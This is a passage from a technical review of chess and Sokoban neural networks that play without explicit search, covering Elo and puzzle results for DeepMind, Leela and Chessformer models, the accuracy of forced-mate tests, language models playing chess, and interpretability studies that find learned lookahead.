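Ruoss and colleagues accept that the state-value method may count as a one-step search, and they claim only that the other two methods play "without search".

They tested all three with small networks of 9 million parameters. The table gives ratings relative to imitation.

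| Training target | Same number of games | Same number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Action values | +492 | +252 |
| State values | +257 | +264 |
| Imitation | 0 | 0 |

When all three networks learned from the same games, the one trained on action values played best, because each position gave it about 29 training examples instead of one. When each network trained on 40 million examples, the action-value and state-value networks were equally strong within the margin of error. Rating moves directly, without evaluating the resulting positions, therefore did not measurably weaken play.

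The network trained to imitate Stockfish's moves stayed about 250 Elo points behind the value networks. If Stockfish gives one move a 61% chance of winning and another 60%, the imitating network learns only that the first is right, while the value networks learn that the choice hardly matters. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on Stockfish's preferences among all the moves would close most of the rating gap, but they didn't test it. Anthony and colleagues had found a smaller effect of the same kind in Hex.

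Giving Stockfish ten times as long to label each move did not improve the network's results on puzzles. Adding layers helped up to a point. Among networks with the same number of parameters, those with two layers solved 62% of the puzzles, those with four solved 76%, those with eight solved 81% and those with sixteen solved 80%. If extra layers let a transformer carry out more steps of something like a search, the benefit ended at about eight layers in these small networks.

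### How strong the networks were

For the first version of the paper, Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players. They anchored the tournament ratings to the largest network's rating of 2299 against bots, so its tournament rating, also 2299, is not a separate measurement. A player solved a puzzle only if it found every move of the solution.

| Player | Method in play | Tournament rating | Rating against bots | Puzzles solved |
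|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | Action values | 2007 | 2054 | 85.5% |
| Transformer, 136 million | Action values | 2224 | 2156 | 92.1% |
| Transformer, 270 million | Action values | 2299 | 2299 | 93.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model | Text prediction | – | 1755 | 66.5% |
| AlphaZero | Policy network alone | 1620 | – | 61.0% |
| AlphaZero | One-ply value lookup | 1853 | – | 82.1% |
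| AlphaZero | MCTS, 400 simulations | 2502 | – | 95.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | Search, 50 ms per legal move | 2706 | 2713 | 99.1% |

The largest network is rated 407 Elo points below Stockfish, its teacher, which implies an expected score of about 9% against it. The network is much faster, however, averaging 57 milliseconds per position compared with about 1.5 seconds for Stockfish in this set-up.

The AlphaZero rows compare the same network playing without search, with one-ply lookahead and with full search. AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million parameters and learned from 44 million games of self-play. Looking one ply ahead with the value output added 233 points to the policy's rating, and a full search added another 649. The policy alone was far weaker than the full search even though it had been trained to reproduce search results.

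In the later version of the paper, with more players in the tournament, AlphaZero's policy network was rated 1777 and AlphaZero with search 2470. The policy network's rating had risen by 157 points, although the anchor was still 2299. The error margins of about 20 points that Ruoss and colleagues give for these ratings therefore don't capture how much a rating can depend on the other players and the tournament conditions.

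The later tournament also included Leela's T82 network, which is a transformer, although Ruoss and colleagues call it convolutional. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes T82 as a transformer with 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads that pass information between squares, and the "24h" in the network's full name matches that number of heads. The convolutional label may come from Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks*, which lists T82's size under "Filters" and "Blocks". Those terms suit convolutional networks, but the list also uses them for Leela's known transformers.

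With one forward pass per move, T82's policy was rated 2292, practically the same as the 270-million-parameter network's rating, although T82 has only 109 million parameters and the larger network needs a separate evaluation for every legal move. Searching with 400 simulations raised Leela's rating to 2858. Search added 566 points to Leela and 693 to AlphaZero, which implies an expected score of only 2% to 4% for each policy alone against the same system with search.

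### Why memory can't explain the results

Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. If the largest network had solved all of these from memory, it would still have solved about 93% of the puzzles it had never seen. Of the ordinary test positions, 14.7% appeared in the training data, mainly because many games begin with the same opening moves. The network chose Stockfish's best move in 69.4% of the test positions. Even if it did so in every position it had seen before, it must also have done so in about 64% of the new ones.

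The network would also have struggled to memorise the data. The training set had about 57 move values for every parameter, and the network went through it fewer than three times. Ruoss and colleagues had removed duplicate positions, so even common openings came up only a handful of times. When they let common positions appear as often as they do in real games, a small network's puzzle score dropped from 83% to 50%. If a network relied on remembered openings, seeing them less often should not have helped it so much.

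These figures rule out simple recall of positions, but the network may still depend on new positions resembling those in its training data. Ruoss and colleagues tested this with Fischer random chess, which follows the usual rules but shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. Their smallest network, rated 2054 against bots in normal chess, reached only 1539. Lichess rates the two games separately, so the 515-point drop is approximate, but the network clearly played worse from unfamiliar starting positions.

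### Help with repetitions and won games

The program that played on Lichess supplemented the network with a check for draws by repetition. A game can be drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network receives only the current position. The program therefore kept a record of the game. If a move would complete a threefold repetition, the program set that move's winning chances to 50%, whatever the network had predicted. This check looks only one ply ahead, so it can't keep an opponent from steering towards a repetition several moves later.

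The network also had trouble finishing won games. The top band covers everything above about 99.2%, which corresponds to an advantage of more than 13 pawns. Ruoss and colleagues also counted every forced checkmate as 100%, so the scores did not favor a quick mate over a slow one. In one game, the smallest network had a mate in three but played a move that led to mate in five. Because the network did not store a plan between moves, it could keep switching between winning lines until it drifted into a draw or made a mistake.

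To prevent some of these failures, the program used Stockfish to choose among the network's top five moves whenever the network gave each of them more than a 99% chance of winning.

This step breaks the condition of playing without search, because Stockfish searches. Stockfish was used only when the game was almost won, so it can't explain how the network reached such positions. But a rating depends on final results, so some of the points in both 2895 and 2299 may be due to Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues call the problem a minor technical issue, which is fair if the question is whether a network can approximate Stockfish's judgement, but less fair if it is whether a network can win whole games alone.

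T82 provides cleaner evidence on that point, because its policy reached almost the same tournament rating while the engine evaluated only one position per move. Leela's networks also avoid much of the repetition problem, because their input includes the previous seven plies and marks repeated positions.

### Two Lichess ratings

Most of the early doubts about the word "grandmaster" concerned the 596-point gap between the network's rating against people (2895) and its rating against bots (2299). The grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500 from the international chess federation, earned in slow games, and Lichess ratings tend to be higher. One regular player estimated that most grandmasters are rated 2600 to 2800 in Lichess blitz, which would put the network at grandmaster level against people but far below it against bots.

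The rating against humans came from only 174 games. Lichess doesn't pair bots with people automatically, so all the opponents had chosen to play a bot. A member of the team replied online that the program had lost only two of 365 games against people, from beginners to grandmasters, and had beaten one grandmaster 6–0 in blitz. Those results were unpublished, but at least one sceptic accepted them. The 365 games are weak evidence without the opponents' ratings, since a player rated 2895 should score 98% against one rated 2200. Six straight wins against a grandmaster are more impressive, since a player of equal strength who never drew would manage that once in 64 matches.

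Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the gap:

- People tend to resign lost games, while many bots play on and give the network a chance to spoil its win.
- Humans and bots seldom play each other on Lichess, so the two groups' ratings may have drifted apart.
- Bots punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

Stockfish's rating supports the explanation that the scales differ. Stockfish is much stronger than the network and any human player, but it earned only 2713 against bots, less than the network earned against people. It played just 30 games, but a rating that low suggests that ratings among bots run well below those among people. The network's 2299 against bots therefore doesn't show that it plays like a person rated 2299.

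Ratings for T82's policy alone vary almost as widely. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports Lichess ratings of 2099 in blitz, 2237 in slower games and 2306 in faster ones. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reports a Lichess rating above 2600 for the same network. Since ratings for one network can differ by about 500 points, a single Lichess rating is poor evidence for or against grandmaster strength.

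There is also good evidence that bots punish mistakes that people miss. Ruoss and colleagues recruited players of national master level and above to study the network's games. The players described its style as aggressive and optimistic, said it gives human opponents difficult decisions, and found that most of its losses to bots each resulted from a single tactical blunder. In one game, the network captured a pawn with its bishop. The opponent pushed the neighbouring pawn, which blocked the bishop's retreat and opened a line for the queen to take it. A four-ply search would have shown that the bishop would be lost.

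In another game, the network gave up a rook for a knight and rated Black's position as better, while Stockfish rated White's as better. One move later, the network also rated White's as better. This second evaluation was sound, but the network had not predicted it when it chose the move.

### Leela's earlier networks

Ruoss and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the strongest chess engine without explicit search. Leela's developers had been training transformers since August 2022. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) compares each new network's policy with that of T78, the developers' strongest convolutional network. BT1, the first transformer, was 13 points stronger than T78, BT2 was 123 points stronger, BT3 was 179 and BT4, finished in February 2024, was 270. BT4 has slightly fewer parameters than T78 and uses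 about 40% less computation per position.

Leela's developers attribute T78's weakness to the slow spread of information through convolutions, as in Go networks. Information takes at least seven steps to travel from one corner of the chessboard to the opposite one, although a bishop can make the trip in one move. They modified the ordinary transformer to let the network adjust the connections between squares to the position, an approach that *Chessformer* later described in full. Ruoss and colleagues also found that a transformer did much better than a simple convolutional network, which solved only 17% of the puzzles. However, they had barely tuned the convolutional network, and AlphaZero's older one did far better.

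*How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network*, from Leela Chess Zero, was the direct reply. Its developers tested their networks on 1,000 Lichess puzzles rated 2200 to 2800 and took DeepMind's results from a chart in DeepMind's paper. With a one-ply value lookup, Leela's newest networks solved clearly more of the hard puzzles than the 270-million-parameter transformer, and BT4 did so even with its policy alone. AlphaZero's value network scored about the same as T30, an old Leela network of similar design, so beating AlphaZero's networks was easy by 2024.

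One side ran this test, and the two teams may have used different puzzles. Puzzles are also an imperfect guide to playing strength. Ruoss and colleagues reported that AlphaZero with search solved only slightly more puzzles than the largest transformer, yet was rated about 200 points higher. But the later tournament confirmed the main objection, because the older T82 had already matched the DeepMind network with far less computation per move. According to Miłosz and colleagues, BT4's policy learned from the visit counts of searches in recorded self-play games. Like the DeepMind network, it was distilled from search, so the choice between them doesn't change the argument about whether a network can play without search.

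Ruoss and colleagues added Leela to the comparison in the later version of the paper and retitled it *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. "Amortized" means that the computation for planning is done once, in training, and its results are reused for all later moves. The new title describes the method and doesn't mention rank. They had already said that their main goal was to test whether a network could approximate a complex search algorithm, and that the difference between the two Lichess ratings didn't affect their main claims.

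### Blitz and human calculation

Extra time on the clock helps human players but not the network. Five minutes over 40 moves leaves 7.5 seconds per move, while a slow tournament game allows several minutes for a difficult decision. A blitz rating therefore compares the network with grandmasters who have little time to calculate.

In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) compared results in blitz tournaments with players' ordinary ratings. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in ratings, even though the players had less than 5% of the usual time. This suggests that much of the difference between stronger and weaker players lies in what they recognise quickly. But they may still calculate in blitz, since a strong player can check a short line in a few seconds, and the results don't show how many moves anyone looked ahead.

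Extra time still matters for top players. Chabris and Hearst (2003), in *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search*, used a chess program to count the blunders of 23 grandmasters. The same players made more and larger blunders in rapid games than in games at the traditional pace. Rapid games are slower than blitz.

In a slow game, a human opponent would have time to find the tactical refutations that bots found, while the network would play no better than in blitz. Ruoss and colleagues limit their grandmaster claim accordingly. They did not test the network under official tournament conditions, and they add that an opponent who played it repeatedly might find weaknesses to exploit, because it plays much the same way each time.

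## Stronger chess networks and the depth at which they fail (2025–2026)

Search-free chess networks have improved since DeepMind's 2024 transformer and now need far less computation per move. Tests on forced checkmates of known length give the clearest evidence so far of how their accuracy falls when the benefit of a good move appears only several moves later.

### A transformer built around the chessboard

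Transformers for text usually treat nearby words as more closely connected than distant ones. Ruoss and colleagues used a similar scheme for chess, with the squares listed in a line. *Chessformer* points out that this weakens the link between opposite corners of the board the most, even though they lie on the same diagonal.

The Chessformer network has one token for each of the 64 squares. Each token records which piece stands on its square now and which stood there in the previous seven positions. Attention then determines how much information square i takes from square j, with a weight proportional to

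exp(q(i) · k(j) / √d + B(i,j)).

q(i) and k(j) are lists of d numbers that the network computes from the two squares, so the first term depends on what the squares contain. The second term is the *geometric attention bias*. To calculate it, the network compresses the whole board into a short summary and uses the summary to mix a set of learned 64×64 templates. A bias of 2 multiplies a square's weight by e², or about 7.4, before the weights are scaled to add up to 1.

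In one position with a white rook on c1, the first term highlights the important pieces and the bias highlights squares a rook's move away. Together they focus attention from the rook's square on a pinned black knight on c5. The bias also changes with the position. In one part of the network, it covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game but mainly king moves in the endgame. A small network of about 4 million parameters with this bias was 83 Elo points stronger than one of similar size with a fixed code for each square.

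The main network has 191 million parameters. It learned from recorded games in which an earlier Leela network searched 600 positions per move, with its policy output trained to reproduce the search's visit counts. The table gives its results from a tournament with 200 games between each pair of players.

| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Billions of operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer network, policy alone | 2374 ± 37 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
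| Chessformer network, one-ply value lookup | 2466 ± 36 | 97.2% | 152 |
| DeepMind's 2024 transformer | 2299 ± 36 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Leela's convolutional network, policy alone | 2096 ± 40 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
| Leela's convolutional network, one-ply value lookup | 2168 ± 36 | 92.5% | 249 |

The policy is rated 75 Elo points above DeepMind's transformer, which implies an expected score of 61% against it, and uses about 1/56 of the computation. Looking one ply ahead adds another 92 points and cuts the share of failed puzzles from 6.5% to 2.8%, so even this network evaluates a move more accurately when it is given the resulting position.

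### Learning to play without a search to copy

A move that suits a player who searches may not suit one who doesn't. Suppose a sacrifice wins only if the attacker finds six difficult moves afterwards. A program that searches before every move can safely choose it, but a policy network that will probably miss one of the six may do better with a quieter move. Miłosz and colleagues argue that visit counts are therefore a noisy guide to the best move for a search-free player. The training games are also a poor match because their players searched, and a network playing without search makes different mistakes and reaches different positions.

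They tried to correct both problems by training BT4, which appears to be the same network as *Chessformer*'s largest, through self-play without search. The network plays 1,024 games at once, choosing each move in one forward pass. When move a leads from position s to position s′, training estimates its advantage as

A(s,a) = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s),

where v is the expected result for the side to move. If v(s) is 0.55 and the opponent's v(s′) is 0.40, the advantage is 0.05, and training makes the move slightly more probable. During training, the network therefore gets to see the position after each move it plays, as TD-Gammon did.

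Left to itself, this method soon stops trying alternatives. In one run, the network ended up putting 99.9% of its probability on a single four-ply opening line. Miłosz and colleagues prevent this with a penalty,

Σ π_base(a) · log(π_base(a) / π(a)),

where π_base is the original policy and π the new one. Suppose the original policy gives two moves 80% and 20%. If training changes this to 99% and 1%, the penalty is 0.43. If the second move falls to 0.01%, the penalty rises to 1.34. If π and π_base changed places in the formula, the penalty would rise only from 0.18 to 0.22, so the network could drop the second move at little cost.

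After 2,000 training steps, the best version was 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo points stronger than the original. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321. Miłosz and colleagues acknowledge that part of this small gain may be luck, because it is the largest result from many settings. A version with π and π_base reversed in the penalty gained 16.2 points, so the choice of penalty made no clear difference to strength.

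Training mostly promoted moves that the network had nearly chosen before. In 71% of the puzzle positions where the original network chose the wrong move, it had ranked the right move second, and the new training corrected 29% of these errors. It corrected none of the errors in the 390 positions where the original network gave the right move a probability below 5%. Longer training might find such moves, but with this method the network has to play a move before it can learn that the move is good.

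### Solving puzzles and winning games

Miłosz and colleagues also trained the original network directly on puzzle solutions to see how far puzzle skill carries over to whole games. This training raised the share of new puzzles it solved from 93.9% to 96.8%, and of the hardest ones from 60% to 68%, but lowered its playing strength by 258 Elo points.

They attribute the loss to training on a fixed set of positions instead of those the network reaches in its own games. The choice of positions may also matter, because every puzzle contains a strong move to find and many positions in a game don't. A network trained on puzzles may therefore attack when it should defend or wait. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

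Another version was trained with a bonus for spreading probability over all legal moves. With a very large bonus, it still solved 83.1% of a puzzle set, but it lost 933 of 1,000 games to the original network. Puzzle scores are therefore poor evidence of overall strength.

### Forced mates

Mate puzzles are still useful for measuring the depth at which a network fails, because the length of the solution is known. In a mate in three, the side to move can force checkmate by its third move. The solution takes five plies (single moves by either side), and a mate in five takes nine.

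Miłosz and colleagues tested BT4 without search on 20,000 puzzles each for mates in one, two, three and four, and on 4,465 mates in five. The network solved a puzzle only if its most probable move kept the mate on course at every turn, and any move that did so counted as correct. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same network on similar puzzles.

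| Mate in | Plies | Solved, Miłosz and colleagues | Implied accuracy on the first move | Solved, Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 3 | 98.8% | 99% | 97.0% |
| 3 | 5 | 92.6% | 94% | 89.0% |
| 4 | 7 | 77.2% | 83% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 9 | 58.0% | 75% | 70.7% |

The first-move figures come from dividing each result by the one above it. To solve a mate in five, the network has to find the first move and then solve the mate in four that remains. If that mate is as hard as an average mate in four, the network solves it 77.2% of the time. Since the network solves 58.0% of mates in five, it would then find the first move in 58.0 / 77.2, or about 75%, of them.

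However, the remaining mate may be easier than average, because the attack is already under way and the defender has few replies. The network's accuracy on the first move would be 64% if it solved 90% of these remaining mates, and 89% if it solved 65% of them.

Even without this assumption, the moves in long mates are harder for the network than those in short ones, whichever moves cause the failures. Its accuracies on the five moves of a mate in five must multiply to 58%, so they average about 90% per move, compared with 99.4% for mates in two. If its accuracy on each additional move were 98.9%, the same as on the first move of a mate in two, it would solve about 96% of mates in five. Rare, equally likely errors that add up over more moves therefore explain only a small part of the decline.

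The two sets of results differ on mates in five, and the reason is unclear. Miłosz and colleagues count any move that keeps the mate on course, and they exclude longer mates, which Lichess puts in the same category as mates in five. Both choices should have made their score higher than that of Lin and colleagues, but it is almost 13 points lower. Dividing successive results from Lin and colleagues gives first-move accuracies of 97, 92, 87 and 91%, so the decline does not continue to the fifth move. In both tests, the network solves nearly all mates in one or two and fails on more than a fifth of mates in four.

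The network's confidence falls even faster. If it sampled its moves from its own probabilities, it would typically complete a mate in one 92% of the time, a mate in three 62% and a mate in five 16%. It therefore often picks the right move by a narrow margin.

A long mate branches far more than a ladder in Go, and its first move may look no better than several others until the defender runs out of replies. That would explain why accuracy falls with depth, though some failures may also be moves that win in another way, which the test counts as wrong. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* also found that a smaller Leela network sometimes identifies the winning move in its middle layers but outputs a different one.

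Depth alone doesn't determine which positions the network gets wrong. Lin and colleagues found a position where White can mate in one move by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of 28.8%, but gives 35.8% to a pawn capture that only checks the king. They trace the error to the network overestimating the need to defend one of White's pawns. The same network correctly finds a sacrifice in a complicated middlegame.

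The 2,000 steps of self-play training raised the share of mates in four that the network solved from 77% to 81% without adding layers or search, so the figures for deeper mates are not a fixed limit of the network. But *CHSM8* (October 2026), a paper on a chess transformer that takes instructions about playing style, notes that search-free networks still make tactical errors that a search engine would avoid.

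### What search still adds

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) measured the value of search over a much wider range than earlier studies. He trained a small AlphaZero-style network with 6.3 million parameters for two and a half days on a single computer with eight GPUs, then had it play Stockfish with different amounts of search.

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
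|---|---|---|
| None, policy alone | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Half of the total gain comes from the first 100 searches. There are usually about a thousand positions two plies ahead, too many for 100 searches to cover, so the network's policy has to select which moves to examine. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 searches still adds 137 points, more than eight times the gain that Miłosz and colleagues got from self-play without search.

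These ratings use Braun's own scale, which relies on a published estimate of Stockfish's strength at fixed search limits, and they can't be compared with *Chessformer*'s. Each also comes from only 100 games against one opponent. With 100 searches, for instance, games against a weaker version of Stockfish gave the network a rating of 2,328 instead of 2,456. A network 30 times larger would probably gain less from search because its policy would already make fewer mistakes, which is consistent with T82's smaller gain in DeepMind's tournament.

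Search only partly makes up for a weak network. Braun also trained a network one-thirteenth the size of his main one to imitate it. With 100,000 searches per move, the smaller network reached a rating of 2,873, about the same as the main network with 1,000 searches.

### Between one forward pass and a search

Miłosz and colleagues count two systems from 2025, among others, as nearly search-free. Hamara and colleagues trained a network to arrange positions in an abstract space according to their value, and their program chooses moves by navigating that space. DiffuSearch, by Jiacheng Ye and colleagues, uses diffusion, a method that starts from a noisy draft and refines it over several passes. Miłosz and colleagues describe DiffuSearch as folding "an implicit search" into the policy.

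Neither system is good evidence that a player can play well without looking ahead. A program that follows a path through an abstract space may be working through future positions in compressed form, as MuZero does. A network that refines a draft several times has more chances to work out consequences than one that answers immediately. A fair test would compare each system with its own network limited to a single pass.

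*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes work in which a language model either guides an ordinary MCTS or writes out the search tree itself as text, line by line. Both methods improved its play, and it reached grandmaster level while examining a number of positions closer to what a human player considers. When the model writes the tree, no separate program does the searching, but the model still explicitly predicts moves and replies before it chooses a move.

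### General language models at chess

A general-purpose language model can name a chess move immediately or reason in writing first. The best-known model that names moves immediately is OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that put its rating at about 1700, and stresses that the model simply predicted the next move. The estimate is close to the model's rating in DeepMind's tests.

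Reasoning models did not immediately play better. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the strongest model tested was OpenAI's o3 at low reasoning effort, with a rating of about 758. That rating can't be compared directly with ratings on other scales, and *LLM CHESS* also tests how well models follow instructions, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes a model play worse. As late as April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported no known language model that had reached competition level by reasoning in words.

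Newer models are much stronger. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) tested several at high reasoning effort in 32 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a rating of 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071. On the scale used, which is based on Lichess ratings, the median FIDE master (two titles below grandmaster) has 2470. The paper did not test the same models without reasoning, so the ratings don't show how much of their strength comes from recognising good moves and how much from working them out in writing.

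Google says in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that its Gemini 3 models, which led its chess leaderboard, use pattern recognition and "intuition" instead of brute-force calculation. As evidence, it cites their written reasoning, which mentions ideas such as king safety and pawn structure. But Google also says that intuition narrows the search, which implies that the models still consider some lines of play.

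Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN, a hybrid that connects a search-free Leela network to a small language model. The language model explains the position, then gives a move and the line of play it expects. To train it, they had the model explain the positions after three candidate moves, combined those explanations into one for the original position, and taught the model to produce the combined explanation directly. They used Stockfish to help filter out mistakes. Over seven rounds of training, QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, still below that of the Leela network inside it.

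QUEEN often picks a good move but predicts a flawed continuation. In 1,000 positions from human games, its first move avoided a serious mistake 97.1% of the time, but only 66.6% of its predicted lines were free of serious mistakes. A line has more chances to go wrong because it contains several moves, but in at least 30% of the positions QUEEN chose an acceptable move and then predicted a continuation containing a serious mistake.

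Much of QUEEN's skill seems to come from the Leela network. When Bhaskar and colleagues gave an early version a written list of the pieces and their squares in place of the network, its rating fell from 1782 to 514, the same as a model that lost every game. But in positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 54% of the time.

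## Lookahead found inside networks that do not search (2019–2026)

A policy network returns only probabilities, so researchers can't read its predictions as they can when a language model writes out the line it expects. They have to look for predictions in the network's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute on the way to the output. Raiman and colleagues did this for OpenAI Five, but they didn't change the activations to see whether its play would change too. Later experiments on the puzzle game Sokoban and on Leela's chess networks did change them.

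### An agent that improves when it waits

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push can make a level unsolvable. The level on the left has one box (B), one target (T) and the agent (A). The arrows in the two plans show which way the box leaves each square.

```
 Level           Plan 1          Plan 2
 # # # # # #     # # # # # #     # # # # # #
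 # . . . T #     # . . . T #     # . > > T #
 # . B . . #     # . > > ^ #     # . ^ . . #
 # A . . . #     # . . . . #     # . . . . #
 # # # # # #     # # # # # #     # # # # # #
```

Both plans take the agent six moves. Pushing the box left instead would leave it against the wall, from which it could never reach the target.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a model-free agent on Sokoban levels with four boxes. Its network runs three recurrent layers three times before each move and keeps its internal state between moves. No part of the network was designed to represent the rules or a tree of moves. After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for a large network without recurrence and 84% for I2A, an agent with a built-in component for simulating moves.

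Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data and do better with more time. To test the effect of time, they made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while its network kept running on the unchanged picture. The agent then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A fixed table of responses to pictures would not improve with waiting, so the network was using the extra steps to improve its play, though the test didn't reveal how.

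### Reading and changing a Sokoban plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside an agent of the same design. In each layer, the network holds a list g of 32 numbers for every square of the board. The researchers trained a *probe*, a small separate classifier, to predict from this list in which direction the agent would next push a box off the square. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. For each answer k, the probe has its own list of weights w(k) and computes

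score(k) = w(k) · g.

The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. Such a simple probe can't solve a Sokoban level by itself, and probes that received the board instead of the activations did much worse. The decoded arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, like those in the diagram. They also became more accurate when the agent had to wait for five steps, which helps explain why waiting improves its play.

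A probe may find information that the network never uses. To test whether the agent uses it, Bush and colleagues added w(k) to g, which always raises the score for k. In the small level above, replacing plan 1 with plan 2 would mean adding the weights for "up" at the box's square and those for "never" at the two squares to its right. They tested such interventions on levels built to have a short and a long solution. The agent normally takes the short one, and an intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level the long way. The table compares the probes' weights with random weights of similar size.

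| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | With random weights | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes made the agent take the long way in about three in ten walking levels, so that test was fairly easy to pass. In the box test, random changes at layer 3 almost always failed, so the 80.6% success rate is good evidence that the agent acts on the route its network represents.

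Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on standard levels of the highest difficulty. Their probe predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy. When they changed the direction the network represented for a box, the actual push changed in 49.3% of cases. The rate was 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if the box went in any of them without getting stuck in an obvious way.

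Changing the network's representation of the agent's own path worked in only 7.1% of cases, far less often than in the tests by Bush and colleagues. Differences between the tests could explain this. Bush and colleagues changed the whole short route and repeated the change at every step, in levels that offered a good alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only one square at a time, and they suspect that the activations for the other squares still contained the old plan. In most cases, the network went back to a better plan once they stopped interfering.

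They also explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Circling gives it more time to compute, and it learned to do this from training on reward alone. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level, and making the agent wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early ones. The decoded plan also improved about 60% faster during circles than at comparable moments. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained new agents with a smaller penalty for waiting than for walking, the agents replaced many of the circles with waiting.

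### Repairing one plan or comparing several

Bush and colleagues think the network performs something like a parallel search from both ends. Their pictures of decoded plans show several routes growing at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes a longer route replaces one that turns out to be blocked, or two boxes swap targets.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They saw the network's plans change, but found no sign that it held more than one plan at a time or gave each one a value. Levels that needed more waiting were no harder for A*, a standard search algorithm. They accept that the network might search in a way their tests missed.

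In the small level, a network that compares plans would represent both routes and estimate how good each is. Another network might form a single route and repeatedly correct the parts that don't fit together. Either would play well and benefit from waiting. The pictures from Bush and colleagues are compatible with both, but researchers have not found the estimates needed for a comparison, so the evidence for repeated correction is somewhat stronger.

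### Future moves inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* examines T82, the Leela network whose policy alone matched DeepMind's transformer. T82 keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and its attention heads carry information between squares.

In one of the test puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. The rook move is the third, counting both sides' moves. The researchers looked for signs that T82 already represented this move when it chose the knight sacrifice.

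They used *activation patching*, which shows what information a decision depends on. It works as follows:

1. Change one detail of the position, such as the place of a single piece, so that the winning move no longer works.
2. Run the network on both boards and store the activations.
3. Run it on the original board again, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed board.
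4. Measure how much less probable the winning move becomes.

The effect is measured as the drop in the move's log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's landing square and the square that differed between the boards, patching the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

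Another method, *ablation*, sets part of the network's computation to zero. One attention head often carries information from the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands. Cutting this connection, one of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

T82 also has heads whose connections follow the movement of a knight, bishop or rook. The researchers took the heads for the piece that would make the third move and blocked the information they carried away from its landing square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer lines, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. In the example, the rook has not yet reached h4, so the network seems to compute what a rook would do from there. The result would be harder to explain if h4 were merely important in the current position.

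A probe also predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. The high accuracy is partly due to the choice of puzzles, since each had a clear best line that T82 played correctly.

### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. A probe identified the seventh move's landing square more accurately on T82 than on an untrained network, but its accuracy was low. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of T82's lookahead.

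Patching the fifth move's landing square had the largest effect when the opponent had just captured the piece that made the third move, and very little effect when the fifth move captured a piece that had just moved. In similar patterns, the head that carries information back from the third move also carried it back from the fifth. T82 therefore seems to reuse one mechanism at different distances.

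Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two good lines, A and B, where T82 gave the first move of each a probability of about one half. Patching the third move of line B often made the first move of line A more probable. This shows that the network represents something about both lines, but not necessarily that it compares them. Probabilities must add up to 100%, so lowering B's probability raises A's. If A and B each have 45% and the patch lowers B's logit by 1, A rises to about 63% even if nothing in the computation for A has changed.

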